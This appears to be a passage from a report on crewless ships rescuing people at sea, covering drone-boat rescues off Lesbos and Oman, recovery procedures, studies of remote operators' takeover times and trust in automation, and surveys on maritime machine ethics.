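The *Mayflower* wasn't built to take anyone aboard, and the voyage didn't test whether its software could recognise a person in distress. Its rule engine could in principle have held rules for distress calls, like the default rules described in the discussion of formal models. But those rules would rarely have applied without a reliable detector, and the ship had no rescue gear, so it could have done little more than send a radio message.

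### A remote-controlled buoy off Lesbos

The first well-documented help from crewless craft came from EMILY, a remote-controlled rescue buoy much simpler than an autonomous ship. CRASAR, a robotics group led from Texas A&M University, brought it to Greece. CRASAR's *EMILY fills “The Gap” between lifeguards in boats and on shore* (2016) describes how the buoy helped four boats carrying 200 refugees arrive safely on the island of Lesbos in January 2016. EMILY could enter the last 100 metres before the beach, where the water was too shallow for patrol boats.

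A lifeguard steers the buoy to people in the water, who hold on while it pulls them to a boat or the shore. CRASAR (2016) compares it to a large life preserver combined with a miniature jet ski. It can also guide a boat to a safe landing place. It reaches about 20 miles an hour and runs for 20 minutes at full power, so it can go little more than three miles each way. RESET's *Robots and Drones Being Used to Rescue Refugees in Trouble at Sea* points out the buoy's main limit, that it can help only people who are conscious and able to hold on.

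Accounts of how many people EMILY saved differ. Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station (2016) credits the buoys in Greece with saving more than 24. The Office of Naval Research's *From Whales to Silver Foxes to Refugees* (2016) reports that people used one to rescue nearly 300. The larger number may include everyone on boats that EMILY guided ashore, some of whom might have landed safely anyway. In either case, a trained lifeguard recognised the danger, chose whom to help and steered the buoy.

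### The rescue off Oman

The closest example of a rescue by a crewless ship came in June 2026, when a US Army helicopter came down off Oman and the Navy sent a Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed boat made by the American company Saronic. DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) reports a military spokesman's confirmation that the boat picked up the two soldiers and carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. CENTCOM's *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026) reports that they were out of the sea within about two hours and in stable condition.

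It's less clear what the boat did by itself. TWZ's *AH-64 Apache Crew Rescued By Drone Boat After Going Down* says it found the soldiers, but DefenseScoop says only that its sensors "likely helped". SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas* describes the boat as powered by artificial intelligence and reports that the Navy sent it to find and rescue the crew. That doesn't establish whether people steered it remotely. Military aircrew usually carry radios and locator beacons, which would have made them much easier to find than a fisherman who has neither.

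It is also unclear how dark it was when the boat reached the soldiers. Baird Maritime puts the crash at about three in the morning local time. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026) puts it about half an hour later and the boat's arrival roughly two hours after that, which would have been close to sunrise. The case is therefore weak evidence that the boat's cameras can find people in the dark.

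The boat doesn't seem to have lifted anyone either. WordlessTech's *Drone Boat Rescue*, which isn't a strong source, says the soldiers climbed aboard and held on to the structure. This is plausible for a boat with low sides, but a cargo ship's deck may be ten metres above the water.

The US Navy had already practised a similar rescue in a Baltic exercise, using uncrewed boats steered remotely from a nearby vessel to recover people playing downed pilots, according to EurAsian Times' *US Navy Uses Unmanned Surface Vessels To Rescue Downed Pilots*. The Business Standard's *What is the sea drone that rescued US helicopter crew?* reports that the Navy plans to buy hundreds of Corsairs, and possibly thousands. There may therefore soon be more cases to learn from.

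### The steps of a recovery

SOLAS has required new ships to have a ship-specific recovery plan since July 2014, and older ships had to comply at their next major survey. The rule and its guidelines assume a crew. IRClass' *Plan and procedures for recovery of persons from the water* (2014) lists ten factors that determine when a recovery is reasonably safe, including the height of the ship's side, the waves and swell, the limits of the equipment, and the available crew and their protective clothing. The owner of an uncrewed ship would have to revise other parts of the plan as well as the crew entry.

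IMO's guide to recovery techniques takes a crew from preparation to care on board. Compared with its main steps, the crewless rescues off Lesbos and Oman were partial:

| Step | What a crew does | What crewless craft did |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Rigs ladders, nets, lines and lights on the way | Nothing comparable; the gear would have to be rigged in advance |
| Give immediate help | Gets lifejackets, lifebuoys or a raft to the people | EMILY brought flotation |
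| Approach | Places the ship to shelter the people without striking them | The Corsair reached two people; no large ship has shown this |
| Bring alongside | Passes a line and draws people or their craft in | EMILY towed people who could hold on |
| Get aboard | Helps people climb, or hoists them, lying flat if possible | The soldiers reportedly climbed onto the Corsair themselves |
| Care | Warms, treats and watches the survivors | Nothing |
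| Deliver | Takes them to a place of safety | The Corsair took them to a crewed helicopter |

The approach is especially difficult for a cargo ship. A common technique is to stop upwind of the people, so that the hull shelters them, and let the ship drift towards them. If the ship drifts at 1 knot and a raft at half a knot, the gap closes by about 15 metres a minute, so a ship that stops 150 metres away has about ten minutes to get a line across. The raft's drift depends on its load. *The Impact of the Improved Search Object Detection* reports tests of rafts for 6, 10 and 20 people, each with one person aboard and then full, with and without a drogue (a small sea anchor). Software that used one drift speed for every raft could misjudge the approach.

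### Cold, injury and lifting gear

In very cold water, a person may gasp uncontrollably for the first minute or so and lose useful movement in the hands within about ten minutes, well before hypothermia causes unconsciousness. A ladder, a net or a buoy to hold on to is therefore most useful in the first few minutes, when a ship is least likely to have arrived. The sea off Oman in June is around 30°C, so two fit soldiers could still climb after two hours. In the North Sea in February, the same boat might have reached them but been unable to get them aboard.

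Cold people can also collapse during the rescue. Water pressure on the legs helps keep blood pressure up, and hauling someone out upright suddenly removes the water's support. Rescuers therefore prefer to lift a chilled person lying flat, with a basket, a cradle or two slings. On an ordinary ship, somebody usually has to go down to the person to fit the sling. A remote-controlled crane could lift an unconscious person but couldn't easily get them into the sling.

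Zelim is trying to remove that need. *Sea Machines Autonomy Selected for Unmanned Search & Rescue Vessel* (Rees, 2023) describes the company's planned Guardian rescue craft, which would send camera images and casualty detections to operators ashore. This was an announcement illustrated with a computer rendering, not a trial. Zelim has also developed a powered conveyor to carry people out of the water. The conveyor is promising for someone who can't hold on, but the boat must still bring it to the person without the hull striking them.

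A convincing test would use weighted dummies, some face down, in waves of measured height. It would measure how many the machine got aboard, how long it took and how much force it put on their necks. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency already has technical standards for approving recovery equipment, which could be a starting point.

Survivors may still need medical care once they are aboard. Stars and Stripes (2026) notes that robots would have limited value for severely injured people when there is no medic. A heated room and a video link to a doctor would help a survivor who can follow instructions, or two survivors who can look after each other, but would do little for a lone survivor who has stopped breathing.

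### Hundreds of people at once

CRASAR's experience in Greece didn't transfer easily to Italy. During a 2016 exercise with the Italian coast guard, CRASAR's director, Robin Murphy, noted that boats off Greece usually carried 40 to 50 people and got into trouble near the shore, while those heading for Italy could carry between 200 and 800.

At that scale, lifting gear limits how quickly a ship can bring people aboard. A device that lifts one person every four minutes without a break would take almost 27 hours to lift 400 people. The Corsair can carry about 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms), or perhaps five adults in wet clothes. A crewless ship would need a wide, low boarding place that many people could use at once, but people too weak to move still couldn't use it.

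When a rescue ship arrives, people in an overcrowded boat may all move to the side nearest the ship and capsize their boat. Crews therefore try to keep the passengers calm and seated, and hand out lifejackets before bringing the boat alongside. A remote operator could speak to the passengers through a loudspeaker and play recorded instructions in several languages, but would have to watch the crowd through a camera and react within seconds.

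Once aboard, survivors need water, toilets, medical care and some protection from one another. The Hong Kong Marine Department's guidance for merchant ships on large-scale rescues refers to the ship's security plan and to guides on medicine, sanitation and infectious disease. A crewless ship can easily keep its engine room locked, but it has no crew to notice that a child has a fever. If it finds a boat with hundreds aboard, it should probably call for crewed help immediately, hand out flotation aids, and take people aboard only if the boat is sinking or help is too far away.

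### Help without recovery

A ship that can't lift people aboard can still improve their chances of survival. Existing equipment could easily provide some of this help, but whether such help satisfies the legal duty is disputed.

Relaying the alert is the easiest task. The message should give the position, the time, the number of people and a picture, and the ship should repeat it until a rescue centre confirms receipt. It is much better for the ship to then stand by than to sail on, because the reported position becomes less accurate every minute. If the ship keeps a raft in view, it can report the raft's drift and guide a helicopter straight to it.

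At night the ship can also light the scene, preferably with lamps aimed at the water so that they don't dazzle people or helicopter pilots. In wind it can shelter a raft with its hull, although this needs the same careful handling as an approach for recovery. Nobody seems to have published a trial of a large uncrewed ship doing this, and one would be easy to run with an empty raft.

Dropping equipment may do the most good. New Atlas cites an estimate that people can survive for 30 to 60 minutes in water of 4 to 10°C, or up to three hours with a lifejacket. A lifejacket could therefore keep someone alive until a crewed lifeboat two hours away arrives. A liferaft is better still because it gets people out of the water, but an empty one can blow away faster than anyone can swim. The ship should release it upwind of the people on a long floating line, so that it drifts towards them and they can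 catch the line. The study of thermal images and drift also shows a prototype raft with a ramp for climbing in from the water, which would help people whose arms are too weak to pull them over the side.

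## Studies of people: remote operators and moral judgement

Dropping a liferaft where swimmers can reach it requires judging the wind, the distance and how much strength they have left. Most designers expect a person ashore to make such judgements, and the MASS Code calls for a human Master who can intervene. Experiments have begun to test how well people do this job, but most deal with avoiding collisions. Their participants had seconds to act, whereas the Master of a ship called to a distant raft may have an hour.

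### Twenty seconds to take control

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 32 navigators and gamers supervised simulated autonomous vessels. They watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, oversaw one vessel or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to act, and worked with or without a decision support system. Each participant faced two emergencies. In the first, the software detected the danger and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the danger and take over unprompted.

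People performed worse when they had three vessels to oversee, only 20 seconds to act, or no decision support. Watching for half an hour bored them but made little difference to their performance. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation of the research ferry *milliAmpere2* to estimate how each condition changed the probability of an error. The time available had the largest effect, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator had a warning. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with the time available. The two papers apparently draw on the same experiment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The experiment also had only 32 participants for the 32 possible combinations of five conditions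 with two settings each, too few to establish how the conditions interact.

The finding about experience is easy to misapply to recognising emergencies. A gamer can probably learn to steer a ferry round an obstacle in an afternoon, but the experiment didn't test whether he could tell that a small boat going round in circles has lost its skipper.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites an experiment by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggests that taking over can require more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. A ship travelling at 12 knots takes 55 seconds to reach a swimmer detected at the range in Zelim's test. An operator who took over in 20 seconds would have about 35 seconds left to steer clear, but if the operator needed a full minute, the ship would already have reached the swimmer. The software therefore has to begin the avoiding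 manoeuvre itself. *Foundation models on the bridge* proposes a similar approach, in which the ship makes a single cautious manoeuvre between the alert and the operator's response, and the operator can override it at once.

Unprompted takeovers are more worrying for rescue. If the software classifies a swimmer as a wave, it raises no alarm, and the operator has to notice the person without help.

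### Captains called to the bridge

Some ocean-going ships may keep a small crew who rest until the software calls them. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues looked for evidence about this arrangement on ordinary ships, where a junior officer calls the captain when something goes wrong. They surveyed 47 master mariners, 38 of whom had answered emergency calls, on average about 11 times in their careers.

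The captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. Nine estimated five minutes for an emergency, and the longest estimate was ten. Captains with more experience didn't report shorter times. In the most stressful call they could remember, they needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes before it was too late to act.

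Of the 37 captains who assessed that call, 27 rated the junior officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms that way. A Master ashore is presumably already at a console, so he doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but he loses the officer who could tell him that the boat to port has been behaving oddly for ten minutes. The captains were a small group of volunteers answering from memory. Distress signals were among the less common reasons for a call, so the captains' estimates mostly concern other emergencies.

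### Watching three ships, or six

The business case for remote operation depends partly on one person looking after several ships. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, considers this likely on long ocean passages. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, describe Porathe's earlier "six-ships concept", in which an operator spends about ten minutes on each of six ships every hour. They reviewed 100 studies and doubt that current displays let an operator effectively monitor even one crewless ship.

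Such a schedule can work for checking engines but is poor for noticing flares. If someone near one of the six ships lights a hand flare at a random time and it burns for one minute, the operator's ten minutes with that ship will overlap with the flare about 18 percent of the time (11/60). In the other 82 percent of cases, the people in distress depend entirely on the software to recognise the flare and alert the operator.

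Operators can look directly at something on a screen without noticing it, so a recording of where an operator was looking can't prove that he saw a person in the sea. In one simulation, 32 people supervised an autonomous ferry, and half of them failed to notice a gorilla among its passengers. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 16 had looked directly at it. With so few participants, the true share who would miss it could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Operators told to watch for swimmers should do better, because a person in the sea is much less unexpected than a gorilla on a ferry.

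Five or thirty minutes of monitoring is also much shorter than a working shift. In a separate study of remote operators, sleepiness peaked after about an hour and a half by day and two hours at night. The owner of a remote operations centre should therefore test operators late in a shift, with the number of ships they will supervise.

### What a screen leaves out

Lützhöft and Porathe explain in *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024) that the officer on watch on an ordinary bridge builds a mental picture of the surroundings, mainly by combining the view outside with radar, weather forecasts, electronic charts and AIS. The officer also keeps plans ready in case something fails. Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that a remote operator lacks the physical cues available on board and so depends more on the technology.

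To judge a rescue, the operator first needs to see the people well enough to count them and tell whether they are moving. A camera may have a narrow view, and a weak link may make the image so blocky that a raised arm looks like a wave. Zhang and colleagues describe a bridge-simulator test in which an operator faced the same encounter with radar alone and then with radar plus a camera that had a limited view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was the safer manoeuvre. The operator said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. The test involved avoiding a ship rather than rescuing people, but it suggests that the choice of camera can affect an operator's decisions.

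A remote operator may have no sound unless the ship has microphones and the link has enough bandwidth for the audio. An officer on board who hears shouting in the dark can turn towards it, but a remote operator listening through a single microphone can't tell where it comes from.

People aboard a ship learn a good deal about the sea from how the ship moves. Seafarers call this kind of awareness "ship sense", and it draws on balance, touch and hearing. Many cameras electronically remove the roll from the picture, which makes a person easier to find but can make a dangerous sea look calm. A remote operator might then order an approach that throws the hull against a raft. Displaying the ship's roll and the measured wave height would restore some of the missing information, but the operator would have to remember to look at it.

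Local knowledge is the hardest kind to transmit. The shape of the seabed can produce steep waves in one wind and not in another. A fisherman who works in the area will know where a drifting boat is likely to end up, but an operator responsible for ships in three oceans won't. The operator could call the local rescue centre, which is another reason to keep a voice connection available when there is too little capacity for video.

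*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes six participants who supervised simulated crewless cargo ships from a prototype control station. Problems of perception remained even though the designers had assumed that each component was reliable. With only six participants, the study can identify such problems but can't establish how common they are.

Researchers can measure what an operator has understood by pausing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking what is happening and what will happen next. Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues applied this technique to remote ship operation in *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*. In a rescue test, researchers could ask how many people were in the boat, whether any had stopped moving, and which way the boat was drifting. An operator who gave the boat's exact bearing but hadn't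 noticed a child in the water would be poorly prepared to decide about a rescue, despite understanding the navigational situation well.

### A man overboard in Stockholm

*Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise that came closer to a real rescue. The researchers staged a series of emergencies on *MF Estelle*, an automated ferry that crosses a canal in central Stockholm. The ferry normally has one operator aboard. For the exercise, he sat on the bridge with the windows covered and relied on camera images, a chart with lidar data and the thruster controls. Three firefighters acted as the rescuers, and three researchers played the passengers.

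First, a dummy in a life vest fell overboard. A passenger threw it a lifebuoy and kept it in sight, while the operator raised the alarm and held the ferry nearby until the firefighters recovered the dummy. Then, during a simulated battery fire, the operator guided the passengers to a rescue craft. He next lost control of the ferry, which began to drift towards an object. He dropped the anchor remotely, and the firefighters towed the ferry.

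The operator felt much calmer than in ordinary safety drills aboard, and thought this helped him think clearly. But he compared the experience to a video game and warned that an operator might react too slowly if the display didn't convey urgency. Calm is useful when choosing between two risky manoeuvres, but the detachment that comes with it may make it easier to decide that a vague shape isn't worth a detour.

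He also had to follow the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers at once, which he called "too many external links". He wanted an overhead view that automatically tracked people in the water, and considered the cameras "nice-to-have" if that view showed where the person was. This is sensible for keeping the ferry clear of a swimmer, but it leaves out too much for deciding whether to attempt a recovery before the firefighters arrive, because a dot on a chart doesn't show whether the swimmer is still holding the lifebuoy.

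The firefighters estimated that help would take about 15 minutes to reach the ferry, or as long as 45 if their units were busy. They wanted the ferry to stay close and someone aboard to keep pointing at the person in the water. On a cargo ship with nobody aboard, cameras and other equipment would have to track the person and throw the lifebuoy. An earlier study, *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025), compared a ferry that had a single operator aboard with one that also had an operator ashore, which keeps someone at the rail to help.

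The exercise was weakest as a test of a lost connection, because the operator could no longer steer but could still drop the anchor. A complete failure of the link would have removed both controls. The participants recognised the danger and asked for clearly marked physical controls that rescuers could operate, including one for the anchor. These are useful in a canal, where a fire brigade can come aboard, but would not help a ship in mid-ocean.

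The exercise had one operator, three firefighters, good visibility and a dummy whose fall everyone expected, so it can't provide a success rate. But it exposed practical faults that a desktop simulator might have missed. For example, the firefighters had to jump onto a ledge to open the ferry's gate, and nobody could start the fire-suppression system from shore.

### Explanations and trust

If an operator can't see everything the ship has detected, the ship's software might at least show the reasons for its advice. For a possible collision, it could display the COLREG rule it applied and a score for how well the manoeuvre complies. For a possible rescue, it could display the image, the probability that the object is a person and the features that raised or lowered that probability.

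Zhang and colleagues find that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than they improve trust. The effect on trust depends on how reliable and predictable the system is, how well it supports the task and what people learned in training. More information doesn't always improve operators' grasp of the situation, because it takes time to read. Most guidelines on making ships' software trustworthy are based on opinion rather than experiment.

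There is less evidence that explanations lead to better decisions. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which spoken prompts about the situation improved novice navigators' awareness and decisions, and others in which warnings on the main chart made operators more responsive and more confident. Veitch and colleagues' participants also did better with decision support. But a prompt or recommendation can help simply by directing attention to the danger or supplying the right answer. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would have to include some wrong advice and compare operators who receive the advice alone with operators who receive the same advice and the reasons for it.

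An invented example shows why wrong advice matters. Suppose the software dismisses 1,000 floating objects as debris, and ten of them are people.

| | Debris queried by mistake | People found | People missed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 50 | 6 | 4 | 94.6% |
| With persuasive explanations | 10 | 2 | 8 | 98.2% |

The explanations make the operators more accurate overall and save the owner 40 unnecessary checks, but twice as many people drown. A company that measured only accuracy or trust would count this as an improvement. For rescue, the most important measure is how often operators catch the software's mistakes about people.

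Operators' stated trust in a system doesn't reveal how they will use it. In simulator training that Zhang and colleagues report, 82.5 percent of cadets and 66.6 percent of experienced navigators said they had only slight trust in the automation. Yet many kept relying on compromised systems in the first simulations, partly because instructors had set up the equipment and trainees seldom questioned it. Operators in a professional control centre may have the same reason to assume that somebody has already checked the equipment.

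*Foundation models on the bridge* cites a simulator study by Hodne and colleagues in which people trusted a conversational radio system less than a human officer. Someone in a sinking boat who hears a synthetic voice may doubt that anyone is coming and may waste battery power calling other ships. A human operator should speak to the caller as soon as possible, even if the software has already understood the message.

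Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues that override buttons give only the appearance of control if operators lack the information, understanding or opportunity to use them.

### Asking people what a ship should do

Experiments with operators can show whether someone is able to carry out a decision, but not which decision is right, and people in the industry have disagreed about that for years. In 2017 Denmark's maritime authority held that some decisions should stay with human operators because the system can't make morally correct ones. In a 25-minute session at a Finnish workshop in 2020, participants used an online board to answer what the ethical basis of the software should be. One note on the board, *MASS 2020 Workshop* (2020), reads "protection of human life as untouchable priority?" Participants also asked how to rank human life,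 the environment and cargo, and how to value environmental disasters.

The notes contain sharp disagreements. One writer calls for a human override button on every ship. Another warns that people are bad at monitoring machines for long periods and that designers shouldn't pretend otherwise. A third asks what human navigators do when they must either collide or run aground. If navigators have a guideline, this writer argues, autonomous ships could follow it. If they don't, it is unclear to the writer why the question is more of an ethical problem for software. A reasonable reply is that a programmer, unlike an officer in an emergency, makes the choice in advance for a whole fleet and has time to think.

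The board is best read as a record of the questions people were asking in 2020. It doesn't give the number of participants or identify who wrote which note, and the space for a summary still contains placeholder text. Nobody voted on whether life was an untouchable priority, so the notes can't show what most participants believed.

One of them cites the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also showed some preference for sparing pedestrians crossing legally and people of higher social status.

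Acting on several of these preferences would be unlawful in a rescue at sea, because the SOLAS duty applies regardless of people's status or how they came to be in danger. Another note on the Finnish board would likewise prohibit any distinction based on personal features when an accident is unavoidable.

The Moral Machine's format also suits ships badly. It offers two certain outcomes, and somebody dies in each. A ship more often has to compare a small chance of saving someone with a delay, and it can usually slow down and check first. A useful maritime survey might begin with the raft example, using an alert that has a 1 percent chance of being real. Half the respondents could read that 99 such alerts in 100 are false, and the other half that one in 100 comes from people who may drown. Since the facts are the same, if the two groups answered differently, the survey would have measured the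 effect of its wording. Researchers should also offer the option to check the alert first, and report separate results for fishermen, seafarers, shipowners and people who have needed rescue.

### What a majority can't decide

Opinion studies are useful in setting a rule. They can show what other seafarers expect a ship to do, which matters because an unpredictable ship is dangerous. Interviews can reveal needs the designers overlooked, such as the handles on the hull that the Stockholm firefighters asked for. If researchers asked several hundred Masters how they respond to doubtful distress calls, the answers would be evidence of the ordinary practice of seamen, which COLREG makes part of the legal standard. The researchers would still have to check the answers against logbooks, because Masters may overstate their willingness to turn back.

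Surveys can also help with choices that the duty leaves open. Finding one more swimmer a year may mean disturbing a ship's operators with ten false alarms a week, and there is no single correct answer to how many false alarms are acceptable. It is fair to ask the people who will bear the burdens and risks, as long as they include those who might be in the water.

The duty to help people in distress is different because it is owed to them. If 70 percent of respondents thought a cargo ship shouldn't lose more than two hours to help a stranger, they would be giving up a claim that belongs to someone else. The stranger hasn't agreed to that limit, and a majority can't decide whether his life matters. Most respondents will never be adrift themselves, and many benefit from cheap shipping.

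Public agreement can change the rescue treaties, which are themselves agreements between governments, if governments amend them openly and accept the new rule for their own citizens at sea. A survey has no such authority, and its respondents accept no obligation by answering. Even a lawful amendment would settle only what is legally required, not whether leaving the man there was right.

Majorities may not produce a usable rule in any case. Suppose a ship with a failing engine can run aground on a rocky islet, on a reef or beside a marina, and respondents divide into three equal groups:

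| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Islet | Reef | Marina |
| Two | Reef | Marina | Islet |
| Three | Marina | Islet | Reef |

Two-thirds of respondents prefer the islet to the reef, two-thirds prefer the reef to the marina, and two-thirds prefer the marina to the islet, so whichever place the programmer chooses, most would have preferred another. She has to ask why they chose as they did. A respondent who picked the marina because repairs would be cheaper gives her a much weaker reason than one who rejected it because there were people in the boats.
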